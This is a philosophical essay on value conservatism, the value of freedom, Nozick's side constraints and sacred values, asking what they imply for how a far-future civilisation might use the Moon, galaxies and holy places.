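Sensory pleasures also have final value, but if a slightly better sensation could replace the one you are having, you have no reason to keep the current one. A conservative who denied this would have to say that existing hedonium (matter organized to produce intense pleasure) should be kept even when a slightly more blissful kind could replace it.

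The other two cases concern restoration. The second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* is lost. Suppose we find a fake written by the medieval philosopher Averroes and could recover Aristotle's book by destroying it. Nebel thinks we would have reason to do so. But existential conservatism supports only the fake, because the fake exists and may be valuable, while the original does not exist. Nebel then imagines that All Souls, the Oxford college where Cohen was a fellow, admits undergraduates, hosts kindergarten birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock record label. If the college could undo all this immediately, Cohen would surely want it to, but his principle gives some reason to keep the college as it has become.

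Attitudinal conservatism does better, since we value a sandcastle partly because it will not last, and we are not attached to individual sensations. We may still be attached to the old All Souls, and we would need time to become attached to the new one. Nebel objects that this view covers too little. He does not value opera or Slavic literature, but he thinks it would be wrong to let them disappear to make room for something he does value. Attitudinal conservatism also gives no direct reason to save a great work of art that nobody appreciates, or a wilderness on a planet nobody has seen.

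Quigley defends a version of the attachment view against these complaints. People suffer when they lose things they are attached to, and everyone has a reason to prevent suffering. Quigley doubts that concern for remote planets is part of the disposition Cohen found in every sane person. Quigley also objects that Nebel's restoration cases test conservatism only if the replacement is at least as good as the original. The rock-label college sounds worse than the old one, so even someone who cared only about value would restore the old one. Quigley thinks we would want the original back for a while even if the replacement were at least as good, because attachment outlasts its object and then fades.

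Quigley's account is close to ordinary experience, but it makes conservatism much less of a threat to welfarism. Its main justification is that people who can never accept what they have, and always look for an improvement, tend to be miserable. A welfarist can agree, and add that beings designed to be content without any attachments would not need a disposition to accept what they have. Quigley also leaves room for the view that accepting the given is good in itself, and only this justification would still apply to those beings.

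### What could be good for a temple

Object-affecting conservatism is most persuasive when applied to people. If someone kills a person and creates a happier one, the death is bad for the victim. Many philosophers hold that coming into existence cannot be better for someone than never existing, so on their view the new person's existence does not make up for the death. Nebel uses this asymmetry to explain why we have reason to preserve things that we would have no similar reason to create. The principle does not cover pleasure, since we care about pleasure for the sake of whoever feels it. It also does not cover the Nazi Party, which is not worth caring about for its own sake even if its survival might be good for it.

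Nebel's principle applies to a temple only if the temple is worth caring about for its own sake and things can go well or badly for it. Some philosophers think that things can go well or badly only for sentient beings. If they are right, the principle gives no reason to spare a temple or continue a ritual, although it still protects the worshippers. Converting the solar system would then satisfy the principle if it gave everyone now alive a long and excellent life, no matter what it destroyed.

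Nebel prefers a broader view, on which grinding up a sculpture is bad for the sculpture. He mentions Richard Kraut's suggestion that something is good for an artefact if it helps the artefact serve its purpose. A sound roof would then be good for a temple, and demolition would be very bad for it. But the suggestion works less well for an abandoned temple, which no longer serves its purpose and might never do so again. For a natural object such as a holy mountain, Nebel cites Judith Jarvis Thomson, who thinks what is good for it depends on what human beings want. If so, a future population could change what is good for the mountain by wanting different things.

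There may be reason to preserve a ritual even though each performance is short. Nebel would say that interrupting a performance is bad for it, but that there need be no reason to prolong it past its proper end. A reason to hold the ritual again next year would have to come from the good of the whole practice. Nebel thinks a friendship goes better if it lasts longer, and a religious practice may be similar enough for the same to be true.

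A temple does not live a life, so whatever is good for it is not welfare. The broad version of Nebel's view is therefore a real alternative to welfarism. Fewer people will accept this version, and Nebel does not insist on it.

### History as part of a thing's value

A consequentialist can explain many of these judgements without any bias towards what exists. According to Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, a consequentialist can count historical significance as a source of final value. A thing's history is not part of its physical make-up, but we may still value it for its own sake. Suppose that an old temple has 10 units of beauty and 3 of historical value, while its replacement would have 11 of beauty and no history. The replacement would be more beautiful but less valuable overall, so someone who only wants the best outcome will keep the old temple.

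This avoids Bader's problem about the bonus, because a new building has no history on the day it opens, though it will acquire one later. If the value comes from age, the new temple will be as old in a thousand years as the old one is now, and planners who think in millions of years may not care much about the delay. The argument for preservation is stronger if the value comes from what happened in a place, because a new temple can never become the one in which a particular saint preached.

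Sass thinks we may still feel we have more reason to preserve historic things than their value alone would explain. In that case, a conservative can appeal to respect for a cultural heritage, or to the virtue of being properly connected with it. He compares the Pyramids with sacred burial sites. Most people would regard the destruction of the Pyramids as a tragedy, although the civilisation that built them is long gone. We may have stronger reason to preserve sacred burial sites if they matter to a living indigenous culture. Over the centuries, a site may become more historically important while fewer people have a living connection with it.

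### The charge of status quo bias

People often prefer what they have for no good reason. In an experiment by the economist Jack Knetsch, students received either a mug or a large chocolate bar and could then swap it for the other. About nine in ten in each group kept what they had. A sceptic may suspect that Cohen's principle comes from the same bias.

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias. Someone who thinks it would be bad to increase something, such as human intelligence, should consider whether it would be good to reduce it. If she thinks that would be bad too, she should explain why the present level is best. If she cannot, she probably favours it only because it is the status quo.

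The test works best against people who claim that a change would have bad consequences overall. Cohen does not claim this. He grants that the new statue would be more valuable but wants to keep the old one anyway, so he does not need to show that the world contains exactly the right amount of beauty. Even without the test, a sceptic can still suspect bias, because the tendency to hold on to things that may explain why students keep their mugs may also explain why philosophers want to keep the old statue.

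In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism About Value* (2015), Nebel replied that favouring the status quo can be fully rational. Some theories of rationality require only that a person's preferences fit together, and a preference for keeping what one has can meet this requirement as well as any other. Other theories require preferences to respond to good reasons, and on those the bias is rational if existing valuable things give us a reason to keep them. The sceptic therefore cannot simply assume that the bias is a mistake, though Nebel's reply does not show that such a reason exists. A conservative would also still have to admit that the students had no good reason to be loyal to their mugs.

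A better test would remove the status quo. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (O'Brien, 2021) argues that Cohen's own examples do not favour his view over ordinary theories of value, and offers a new case. It compares two histories of a universe with no beginning and no end. In one, a valuable thing has always existed until something permanently destroys it at a certain moment. In the other, the same thing comes into existence at that moment and lasts for ever. The thing exists for equally long in both histories, and the person choosing between them has the same amount of contact with it in each. If she still prefers the history without the destruction, her preference is not just attachment to what she already has.

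Quigley accepts that this isolates a conservative intuition, but doubts that it is strong. Someone who thought the two histories equally good would not seem insane, whereas Cohen thought that every sane person was somewhat conservative. The comparison suggests that much of the force of Cohen's examples comes from attachment and history, and that something's mere existence adds only a little.

### Traditions that have to change

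Many traditions would die if nobody could change them, whereas a statue survives by staying more or less as it is. A language, for example, needs new words for new things. At Ise in Japan, carpenters have rebuilt the main shrine in fresh timber every twenty years for centuries. A rule against replacing existing buildings would preserve the current shrine but end the tradition of rebuilding it.

Conservatives can allow for this. McPherson says that his kind of conservative affirms what is good in the world without endorsing everything about it, and reforms things to conserve that good. But Scheffler's reasons for following tradition conflict when it comes to reform. If a tradition is valuable because it stores experience, its followers should revise it as they learn more, but if it is valuable because it gives them a home in time, they need it to stay recognisably the same. Loyalty could support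 either course, depending on whether the people who handed down the tradition would have welcomed the revision.

The transformed All Souls shows that a tradition does not survive every change. Whether it survives cannot depend only on the result. Suppose planners rewrite a liturgy overnight to make worshippers happier, while a congregation elsewhere arrives at the same text over four centuries of argument about what its prayers mean. Only the congregation has plausibly continued the old tradition, because its members made each change for reasons the tradition had taught them.

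A civilisation that wanted to keep such a tradition alive could protect the community, its meeting places and its freedom to argue, but could not also guarantee that any particular prayer would survive. Over a million years, the practice might change beyond recognition or its members might give it up. Planners could prevent this by fixing the words and training people to recite them, but they would then be preserving a performance of the tradition as it stood when they intervened.

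## The view that freedom limits what may be done for welfare

Planners who train worshippers to recite a fixed liturgy may preserve the words, but they also decide how other people will live. Someone who believes in freedom would object even if the worshippers ended up happier. She might think freedom is a good, so a future with more of it is better, other things being equal. Or she might think people's freedom limits what anyone may do to them, however much good it would do. In *Freedom's Values*, Intropi connects these claims with different attitudes. We promote freedom if we regard it as a good, and we respect it if we are concerned with how people ought to treat one another.

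The two attitudes conflict when restricting a few people would protect the freedom of many. Suppose a sect is recruiting openly, has broken no law, and will probably take power and close every newspaper. Locking up its members now would leave more freedom in the world. Someone who only wants to promote freedom has a strong reason to lock them up, while someone who treats freedom as a limit will say that nobody may imprison people who have done nothing wrong.

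### Counting options

A planner who wants to increase freedom has to know which of two situations contains more of it. Economists usually begin with a person's opportunity set, the list of options from which she can choose any one. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for ranking these sets. Below, ~ means "offers exactly as much freedom as", ≻ means "offers more freedom than", and ≽ means "offers at least as much freedom as".

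1. Any two sets with a single option offer equal freedom, since neither leaves anything to choose: {x} ~ {y}.
2. Two different options offer more freedom than one of them alone: {x, y} ≻ {x}.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they compare: A ≽ B if and only if A ∪ {z} ≽ B ∪ {z}.

If the ranking is also transitive, the only rule that satisfies all three axioms is that A offers at least as much freedom as B exactly when A contains at least as many options as B.

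An example shows why. One woman can become a farmer or a nun, and another can become a sailor or a clerk. By the first axiom, {farmer} ~ {sailor}, and adding "nun" to both gives {farmer, nun} ~ {sailor, nun}. The first axiom also gives {nun} ~ {clerk}, and adding "sailor" to both gives {sailor, nun} ~ {sailor, clerk}. So the two women are equally free. By the second and third axioms, an extra career would make either of them freer. Similar steps work for larger sets.

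Pattanaik and Xu themselves called this rule naive. *Ranking Sets of Objects*, a survey of such rankings, recounts Sen's objection to the first axiom and quotes his example of a man who wants to walk home from the office. In one case he may only walk, and in the other he may only hop on one leg. Sen thought it absurd to say that the man has equal effective freedom in both cases.

One remedy is to count a new option as adding freedom only if some reasonable person would prefer it to every other option on the menu. Jones and Sugden explored this idea nearly a decade before Pattanaik and Xu and found that it conflicts with the first axiom. Every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping, so adding walking to hopping increases freedom ({walk, hop} ≻ {hop}), while adding hopping to walking does not ({walk, hop} ~ {walk}). It follows that {walk} ≻ {hop}, which contradicts the first axiom.

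If we give up that axiom, we have to decide whose preferences count. But if we count the person's own, others could make her freer by changing what she wants. In *Grounding Equal Freedom* (Costella, 2021), an interview, the philosopher Ian Carter mentions an East German dictionary that defined freedom as "the recognition of necessity". A government that taught people to want only what they would get anyway could claim to have freed them. Jones and Sugden avoid this by asking what reasonable people might want in her position, though a civilisation that designs minds could also influence what reasonable people want.

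Counting also ignores how similar the options are. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, describes a later proposal by Pattanaik and Xu to sort similar options into groups and count the groups. A menu of fifty almost identical kinds of bliss and one life as a farmer then has two groups, fewer than the three in a menu of farmer, nun and sailor. Klemisch-Ahlert proposes measuring the range of the options instead. If someone can already work 20 or 40 hours a week, adding the option of 30 doesn't widen the range, but adding 60 does.

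None of these measures depends on why an option is missing. The survey gives the example of a man who cannot become a footballer, either because the state bars black players or because he has a physical disability. His opportunity set may be the same in both cases, but many people would say the ban takes away more of his freedom.

### Freedom apart from the options

Carter, in *The independent value of freedom* (1995), argued that freedom has value beyond the value of the particular things one is free to do. If he is right, asking only how good each option is would miss part of freedom's value. For example, someone who does not know what she will want in ten years has a reason to keep her options open, just as she has a reason to save money before she knows what she will buy.

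That reason could still be entirely about her future welfare. To test for a further value, suppose a man wants only to be a carpenter, will never change his mind, and does not mind when the government closes every other trade to him. Carter can say that the man has lost something of value, even though he lives exactly as he would have anyway. *The importance of liberty is not in its value* rejects this kind of claim and treats freedom as a condition for some actions to have value. A religious vow, for instance, may be worth little if the person had no alternative. On this account, closing the unwanted trades might make the carpenter's work less valuable, but options are not good in themselves and planners have no reason to create more of them.

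### A universe with as much freedom as possible

Suppose Carter is right and planners decide to fill the affectable universe with as much freedom as they can. If they measure freedom by adding up everyone's options, they will want as many choosers as possible, each with as many options as possible and using as little matter and energy as possible. A small digital mind that spends its existence picking one number out of a trillion would score very well on this measure, even if it did not enjoy picking the number or do anything with it afterwards.

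Grouping similar options would exclude that mind. The planners would have to create beings with substantial alternatives, such as different places to live, kinds of work and ways of worshipping. The result might resemble the common-sense utopia of Moorhouse and MacAskill, whose inhabitants can choose among many cultures. Existing traditions would have a place in it as options, but a monastery would matter only because people could join it, so a good replica would do as well. The planners would also have reason to loosen customs that narrow people's lives, at least where members could not leave.

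Alternatives also need spare resources, because once a civilisation has committed a star to one project, nobody can choose to use it for another. Planners might therefore leave much of the universe untouched so that later generations could decide what to do with it. But if every generation reasoned this way, nobody would ever use the part left untouched.

A different measure might make freedom a bounded value. According to the survey, Hillel Steiner measures a person's freedom by dividing the number of actions on a list that they are free to perform by the total number on the list. This ratio cannot exceed 1, so planners who cared about each person's ratio could reach the maximum by removing obstacles, without filling galaxies with people. Many people may hold a similarly modest view. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe an "easygoing liberalism", the view that material abundance and individual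 freedom are basically enough for a mostly great future, more or less whatever people choose to do with them.

### Nozick's side constraints

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick argued that rights are side constraints on what we may do, and do not merely give us a goal of minimising violations. In his example, a mob enraged by a crime will kill and burn in part of a town unless the authorities punish a man they know to be innocent. They should punish him if their goal is to minimise serious violations of rights, which Nozick calls a "utilitarianism of rights". But if his right not to be punished is a side constraint, they may not, even though the mob will violate the rights of many more people.

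Nozick's defence begins with the fact that people have separate lives. Someone who goes to the dentist accepts pain now to avoid more pain later, and she herself benefits. Society cannot make the same trade as if it were one larger person, because the innocent man suffers while others benefit. John Rawls had made a similar objection, that utilitarianism ignores the distinction between persons. The National Academies Press' *Different Ways of Thinking about Value* illustrates the objection with an action that greatly harms a few people to bring trivial benefits to many.

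This explains why a large total of small benefits might not justify a serious harm. It explains less clearly why the authorities should let the mob violate many people's rights rather than violate one person's themselves, since the mob's victims are separate people too. Some later philosophers answered that if it were permissible to sacrifice the innocent man, everyone, including the mob's victims, would have a lower moral status, because others could permissibly use them in the same way. The victims might still reasonably prefer survival to the higher status.

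A large enough future makes constraints harder to defend than any threat from a mob does. Nozick left open whether we may violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". Most people who believe in rights would seize a private observatory if that were the only way to save humanity from an asteroid. But if failing to create trillions of happy beings also counts as a catastrophe, a large enough project to create them could override anyone's rights. A defender of constraints can answer that the asteroid would kill people, whereas nobody suffers from never having existed. This answer will not satisfy those who share Ng's view that creating a happy person is as good as benefiting an existing one.

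Strict constraints are also hard to apply to risky choices. In *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, Cote (2021) argues that we cannot coherently extend the absolute priority of rights over good consequences to uncertain choices without undermining the reasons for that priority. If we may never risk violating a right, we can hardly do anything. Suppose we instead allow acts with a 0.1 per cent chance of a violation. A thousand independent acts like this have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one violation, so a civilisation that follows this rule for long enough will almost certainly violate rights. Cote prefers a moderate view that weighs respect for liberty against welfare.

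### Two readers and one book

Kaplow and Shavell's theorem showed that giving weight to a shrine can conflict with the Pareto principle. Sen had found a similar conflict involving personal liberty in 1970. Van Hees, in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, credits this "liberal paradox" with starting interest in the formal study of rights and freedom. Sen's example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two possible readers, Prude and Lewd. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

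Prude would most like nobody to read the book. If somebody must, he would rather read it himself than let it corrupt Lewd. Lewd thinks it a waste if nobody reads the book, and would enjoy it himself, but would most like Prude to have to read it. Their rankings, from best to worst, are:

- Prude: nobody reads it, Prude reads it, Lewd reads it.
- Lewd: Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, nobody reads it.

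Sen then asks how society should rank the outcomes.

1. "Nobody reads it" and "Prude reads it" differ only in what Prude reads. This is his own business, so his preference should decide, and "nobody" ranks higher.
2. "Lewd reads it" and "nobody reads it" differ only in what Lewd reads. By the same reasoning, "Lewd" ranks higher.
3. Both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so by the Pareto principle "Prude" ranks higher.

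Society now ranks Prude above Lewd, Lewd above nobody, and nobody above Prude. Whichever outcome it picks, another one ranks higher.

Sen himself responded by limiting the Pareto principle. He argued that a unanimous preference should not always prevail if it depends on people's wishes about each other's private lives. If we disregard those wishes here, Lewd reads the book.

Allan Gibbard proposed limiting liberty instead, by letting people waive their rights. If Prude insists on not reading the book, Lewd will read it, which Prude likes even less than reading it himself. Prude therefore has a reason to waive his right and read it. After the deal, though, he would still prefer not to read the book, and someone may have to watch him to make sure he does. Liberals might dislike a solution that needs this kind of supervision.

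Nozick holds that rights leave certain matters to individuals, and that social choice concerns only what is left. Rights therefore do not rank outcomes. Prude decides not to read, Lewd decides to read, and no cycle arises. There is still another possible outcome that both men would prefer, but Nozick sees nothing wrong with that unless they choose to make a contract.

Some writers avoid the paradox by assuming that people mind their own business, but this seems a poor assumption about disputes over the future of the universe. Traditionalists might find it unbearable that a distant galaxy is full of hedonium, even if none of them will ever go there. If the galaxy is the hedonists' own business, Sen's approach treats the traditionalists' wish to keep it free of hedonium like Prude's wish about Lewd's reading. On Gibbard's approach, the hedonists could waive their right to convert the galaxy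 in return for something they want more. The traditionalists may reply that what happens to a galaxy is nobody's private affair. If so, the paradox does not arise, but the hedonists also cannot appeal to liberty to defend converting the galaxy.

### Economic growth within rights

In *Stubborn Attachments*, the economist Tyler Cowen argues, out of concern for the distant future, that we should maximise sustainable economic growth without violating human rights, which he considers nearly absolute. He sometimes calls himself a "two-thirds utilitarian", because he looks first at human well-being but thinks that justice sometimes outweighs it. A government should not take someone's kidney by force, for example, even if she can live without it and another person needs one. But Cowen also says that we should not end civilisation for the sake of justice, so his constraints have exceptions in extreme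 cases.

Cowen explains the importance of growth with the Crusonia plant, an imaginary crop devised by the economist Frank Knight that produces more each year without any care. He rejects the idea that benefits matter less just because they come later, so small differences in growth become very important. After 500 years, an economy growing at 2 per cent a year is almost 138 times as large as one that began at the same size and grew at 1 per cent. A planner could use such figures to justify forced labour for an entire generation if it raised growth permanently, but Cowen's constraint forbids this. His scepticism about long-range prediction also supports the case for rights, because the forced labour would be more certain than any benefits centuries later.

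Growth is a less useful goal on a cosmic scale, where resources eventually run out. If a civilisation used one star today and 2 per cent more each year, it would need all 2 × 10²¹ stars in the affectable universe after about 2,500 years, long before it could reach the far side of the Milky Way. Better technology would let output grow faster than the number of stars in use, but presumably not for ever. Planners would eventually have to decide what to do with a roughly fixed stock of matter. Cowen's pluralism is more relevant to that decision than the growth rate is. He counts beauty, justice and human well-being among the things that matter, so he need not want the largest possible economy of contented minds.

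### Happiness machines and the people who build them

Suppose settlers fill an empty galaxy with Moorhouse and MacAskill's happiness machines, which are blissful but lack autonomy. The settlers act freely and use only matter that belongs to nobody. The machines did not exist to refuse their creation, and nobody prevents them from doing anything they want afterwards. A side constraint against coercion therefore gives no reason to object, and it may even protect the settlers, because stopping them by force would interfere with their freedom.

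Someone who wants to promote freedom does have an objection, since the same matter could have supported people who decide how to live. The settlers might try to satisfy her by giving each machine a button that selects among a thousand kinds of bliss. This is a great improvement if she measures freedom by the number of options. But the button does not serve two of the purposes of freedom that the survey lists. John Stuart Mill valued choice partly because it develops our faculties, and Nozick thought that people give their lives meaning by shaping them according to an overall plan, but the machines do neither of these things. She might therefore want to stop the settlers by force, accepting a small loss of freedom now to create much more later.

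It seems hard for a believer in constraints to say that the settlers wrong the machines by making them this way. These particular machines would otherwise never have existed, and they enjoy their lives. They also lack the capacity to plan a life, on which Nozick bases people's rights. The complaint is much stronger if the settlers disable a developing mind that would have become autonomous, because that mind loses something it would otherwise have had.

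Existing people might also ask to become happiness machines. Nozick thought a free society would allow someone to sell himself into slavery, so he would presumably allow this too. Mill thought freedom does not include the freedom to give it up permanently. If Nozick is right, a civilisation could gradually lose all its freedom without anyone violating a constraint, provided each person consented.

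Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that the first settlers in space could capture nearly all the resources that will ever be available to us. If they did so without coercing anybody, a rule that only forbids coercion would let a handful of people fill billions of galaxies with happiness machines. Believers in constraints could also hold that everyone has a claim to a share of unowned resources. Nozick accepted a weaker condition, adapted from John Locke, that taking something unowned must not make others worse off. The settlers could probably meet it, because most people would never have reached those galaxies anyway.

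## Sacred places and the refusal to trade them

People sometimes object to what others do with a place that nobody owns and that they will never visit themselves. In January 2024 Peregrine, a private American lander, set off for the Moon. It carried instruments for NASA and small capsules of human remains for two companies that sell memorial flights. Buu Nygren, the president of the Navajo Nation, had written to the US government asking it to delay the launch. He explained that the Moon is sacred to the Navajo and that leaving human remains there would desecrate it.

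NASA had faced the same objection in 1998, when its Lunar Prospector probe took some of the geologist Eugene Shoemaker's ashes to the Moon. After Navajo protests, the agency apologised and promised to consult the tribe if it planned anything similar. This time NASA replied that Peregrine was a private mission and that it had no control over the other cargo. Celestis, one of the memorial companies, denied that its capsules desecrated anything and said that no religion should decide which missions may fly. Peregrine began leaking propellant soon after launch and burned up in the Earth's atmosphere ten days later, so none of the remains reached the Moon.

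Nobody on Earth could have seen the capsules, so a welfarist would look for harm in the distress of the Navajo who knew about them, and weigh it against the comfort of the families who had paid for the flight. But Nygren's objection was that people should not treat the Moon in this way, which would also apply to a secret landing that upset no one. The objection also had little to do with quantity, so an offer to use smaller capsules or pay compensation would not have addressed it.

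### This place and no other

McPherson (2017), in *Traditional Morality and Sacred Values*, describes a sacred value as something that deserves reverence, and that we must therefore treat in certain ways and, above all, not violate. He thinks horror is the right response to a violation. His main example is human life. If a man murders a stranger, we can list the pleasures the victim will miss, the choices he can no longer make and the threat to public order, but McPherson thinks this list omits the main thing, which is that the murderer destroyed something profoundly precious. Similarly, if a company levelled a holy mountain, a believer might agree that it drove pilgrims away from the valley and caused a great deal of grief, but think the worst part was what it did to the mountain itself.

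Refusing to trade a sacred place goes further than Cohen's attachment to particular things. Someone who loves an old statue has a reason to keep it, but might still sell it to pay for an operation. Someone who holds a shrine sacred may think she could not decently sell it. She need not rank the shrine above any amount of welfare (lexical priority), because she may refuse to rank the two at all.

People who hold a place sacred also tend to deny that a copy could replace it, though how strictly depends on what made the place sacred. A Catholic bishop can consecrate a new parish church and release the old one for other uses, but Catholics have no procedure for replacing the site of the crucifixion, which is holy because of what happened there. As far as anyone knows, the Moon became sacred to the Navajo without any rite that they could perform on another moon. A civilisation that wanted to rearrange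 its holy places would therefore have to ask the people who hold them sacred which ones can be moved, and would sometimes be told that none can.

Switzer (2023), in *Placed*, would object to calling a place a value. Drawing on Indigenous and anticolonial writers, Switzer describes people as members of a place, along with its rivers, animals and ancestors, and argues that place is the standpoint from which people value anything, "not one among other values". Switzer quotes the Mojave poet Natalie Diaz, who writes that she carries a river and that this is not a metaphor. If a river is part of who someone is, offering to buy it is rather like offering to buy their memory.

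Switzer presents this as the "given" that Cohen sought when he said we must accept some things as they are. Cohen was vague about which things he meant, but Switzer identifies the places where particular communities have their roots. This gives less reason to leave an uninhabited galaxy as it is. Planners might also point out that communities can put down roots again elsewhere, since Switzer's own examples include enslaved Africans who rebuilt communities in the Americas through ritual and shared memory. But those people were repairing a loss that others had forced on them, and their success does not excuse whoever caused it. Recreating a place elsewhere can also displace what was already there. Switzer opens with the novelist Jamaica Kincaid's complaint that the English did this by turning everywhere they went into England.

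McPherson says that it takes a proper upbringing to see that a place deserves reverence, and that people who don't see it may have missed that upbringing or been misled by bad moral theories. This could be true, just as some music means little to an untrained ear, but it also allows a believer to dismiss every dissenter in advance.

McPherson's other support for traditional morality is easier to check. He expects moral traditions in good order to converge on a common morality, despite differences of detail. Many cultures have holy ground, which suggests some agreement that places can deserve reverence. But the traditions disagree about which places deserve it, which is what a planner choosing between two mountains needs to know.

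One liberal response is to leave the matter to individuals. McPherson discusses the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who accepted that some things are sacred but wanted public policy to put each person's conscience first, because people disagree about which things are sacred. McPherson answers that a value that must give way to individual choice is not sacred. Dworkin's policy also faces a more practical difficulty in the Moon case. It would let the Navajo revere the Moon and let the families send ashes there, but the ashes would then be on the Moon that the Navajo revere.

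### Plastic trees

In the early 1970s, officials in Los Angeles County decided to line a boulevard with more than 900 plastic trees and shrubs because a new culvert had left too little soil for real ones. An article in *Science* suggested that people could learn to enjoy such substitutes, much as advertising had taught them to enjoy wilderness. Laurence Tribe, a law professor, asked what was wrong with plastic trees if people came to want them.

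Tribe (1974), in *Ways Not to Think About Plastic Trees*, describes what happens to a sense of obligation when people have to present it as a preference. He imagines somebody who feels that she owes it to a wilderness to stop a strip mine. To be heard, she has to talk about what people want, so she says that hikers will lose a view and that future generations will never see the wildlife. Others can then compare these wants with what people want from the coal, most easily by putting both in dollars, which turns her obligation into one price among others. Tribe thinks that people who keep arguing this way eventually lose the feeling that made them object.

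He does not object to the arithmetic. An analyst can calculate what it would cost to leave the valley alone without claiming to know what the valley is worth. Similarly, a family can know exactly what it spends on caring for a grandmother and still be insulted by an offer to buy her, because the offer treats her as something the family might sell.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues explain this with an idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz, that some commitments partly consist in refusing to make certain comparisons. As they write in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000), "To compare is to destroy." A man who works out how much money it would take for him to betray his friend has already become a worse friend, even if he concludes that nobody could pay that much.

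Much of the disagreement about radical optimisation depends on whether the matter of the universe is available for our projects until someone shows otherwise, or whether some of it was never ours to use. An economist will say that people trade sacred things against welfare all the time without admitting it, since the money for a cathedral roof could have bought medicine. By the same reasoning, a civilisation that leaves the Moon untouched has given up whatever else it could have made from it. A believer who thinks the Moon was never ours to use need not accept this description. Someone who doesn't steal his neighbour's car hasn't given up a car for his neighbour's happiness, because the car was never his.

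Tribe thinks that people who feel awe at a canyon and people who feel awe in Chartres Cathedral are responding to something similar, so he does not confine the sacred to nature. But he warns that treating everything as sacred would also protect existing injustices, and could keep people who are now poor or oppressed in that condition. He also does not want us to keep every sacred thing forever. A canyon may be entitled to a natural death, and someone who artificially preserves it for the view has again put human wants first. Tribe proposes giving natural objects legal rights, with guardians to speak for them, but he allows that other claims could sometimes override those rights. McPherson would probably find this too weak for anything truly sacred.

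### Respect for what nobody controls

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On green* (2024), imagines someone casually cutting down a giant, ancient redwood for lumber. This seems wrong to him, but he has trouble saying why. When he stands beneath such a tree, he is not thinking about the vaccine ingredients the forest might contain, the people who love the tree, or the animals that live in it. He does not believe the tree is conscious, and talk of its rights seems strained to him. He thinks the woodcutter lacks some kind of respect, but he cannot fit it into the categories that moral philosophers normally use.

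Carlsmith calls the attitude "green", after the colour that stands for nature and tradition in a card game. His essay is part of a series about control in an age of advanced AI. He expects knowledge and power to grow enormously, and he suspects that anyone with that much power would need the attitude more than we do. People often explain it as a form of caution, because forests and customs are complicated and we may damage them without understanding how. If caution were the only reason for it, a civilisation with enough knowledge could give it up.

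He offers two thoughts about what it might consist in. The first is that some of the things we care about are outside our heads. If a person's history is part of who she is, an old place may contain something that matters to her but that she has not yet discovered, and using up the place could cut her off from part of herself. The second is that we take joy in what we have not mastered. Love is an example, because we love someone else, who can surprise us and look back at us. A pilgrim climbing a mountain does not choose its shape or its weather. If planners redesigned the mountain each year to match the wishes of the previous year's pilgrims, the climb might be more pleasant, but she would encounter little besides human preferences. Tribe similarly worries that a world made wholly to suit us would leave us nothing outside ourselves to measure ourselves against.

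Carlsmith thinks the respect he feels may turn out to be a confusion, because it seems to depend on a tree's size, age and charisma, which look like arbitrary grounds. He also takes seriously the charge that reverence for nature makes people complacent about suffering. He discusses a story by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in which wizards defend the balance of the world while other people starve, and a character accuses them of saying "balance" whenever they don't want to bother helping. Cancer is also ancient and hard to master, but nobody thinks we owe it respect, so the attitude depends on a prior judgement about which things are worth respecting.

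Like Cohen's idea of accepting the given, it may also protect less than people who hold places sacred would like. A civilisation could satisfy it by leaving some galaxies wild, or by creating free beings who behaved unexpectedly, and still dismantle every mountain anyone has ever worshipped.

### Forbidden trades in the laboratory

Psychologists have studied how people react when someone proposes trading something they hold sacred. Tetlock and colleagues define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having infinite or transcendent significance, which rules out comparing it with ordinary values. This definition concerns what communities profess, and they note in a footnote that people's actual choices may not live up to it. McPherson's definition concerns what deserves reverence, so a community could treat something as sacred and be wrong.

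In the first of five studies, researchers asked political activists of many kinds about buying and selling things. Some of the trades were routine, such as paying for a house or a gardener, and others were "taboo", such as paying for votes, babies or body organs. A second experiment described a hospital administrator deciding whether to pay for an operation to save a sick boy. In one version, he could instead spend the money on the hospital's other needs. In the other, he could instead save a different child, a choice the researchers call a tragic trade-off because both sides are sacred. The taboo trades provoked moral outrage. Participants also thought badly of an administrator who took a long time to choose between the boy and the money, even if he saved the boy, but they thought better of him if he took a long time to choose between the two children. People who had merely contemplated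 a taboo trade tended afterwards to want to reaffirm their values, which the researchers call moral cleansing.

This fits the idea that comparison itself is the offence. But a later review, *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003), reports that people often accept a taboo trade once somebody has redescribed it as a routine or tragic one. A planner who proposes to swap a shrine for raw materials will cause outrage, but might cause much less by saying that the materials will keep people alive. The second description may give people relevant information that the first left out, or it may lead them to accept a trade they would reject if they saw it clearly. We can't learn which from the experiments, because the answer depends on what the shrine and the lives are worth.

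A second line of research tests whether people mean it when they call a value absolute. *What's bad is easy*, a paper on taboo values and emotion, associates this work with Jonathan Baron, who calls values that people say they will not trade "protected values". In 2000 Baron and Sarah Leshner reported that many people would accept a violation of a value they had called absolute when the harm was small or very unlikely and the benefit was large.

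Infinite value runs into the same trouble with risk as absolute rights do. The guardians of an infinitely valuable burial ground could never let an aeroplane fly over it, because it might crash. Some researchers have concluded that the values people call sacred are only "pseudo-sacred", which seems right if "sacred" means infinitely valuable. But guardians who accept a small risk to the burial ground may still refuse to sell it. Parents drive their children to the beach knowing that there is a tiny chance of a fatal crash, yet no sum of money would persuade them to accept a child's certain death. An economist could calculate a price for the child from the small risk, but most parents would say that taking an ordinary risk doesn't mean they would accept the child's death for that price.

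### Offers for holy land

Most of these laboratory participants were Americans with little at stake. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod contrast the usual recruitment of American college students with surveys of people living through a conflict. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its ally Islamic Jihad.

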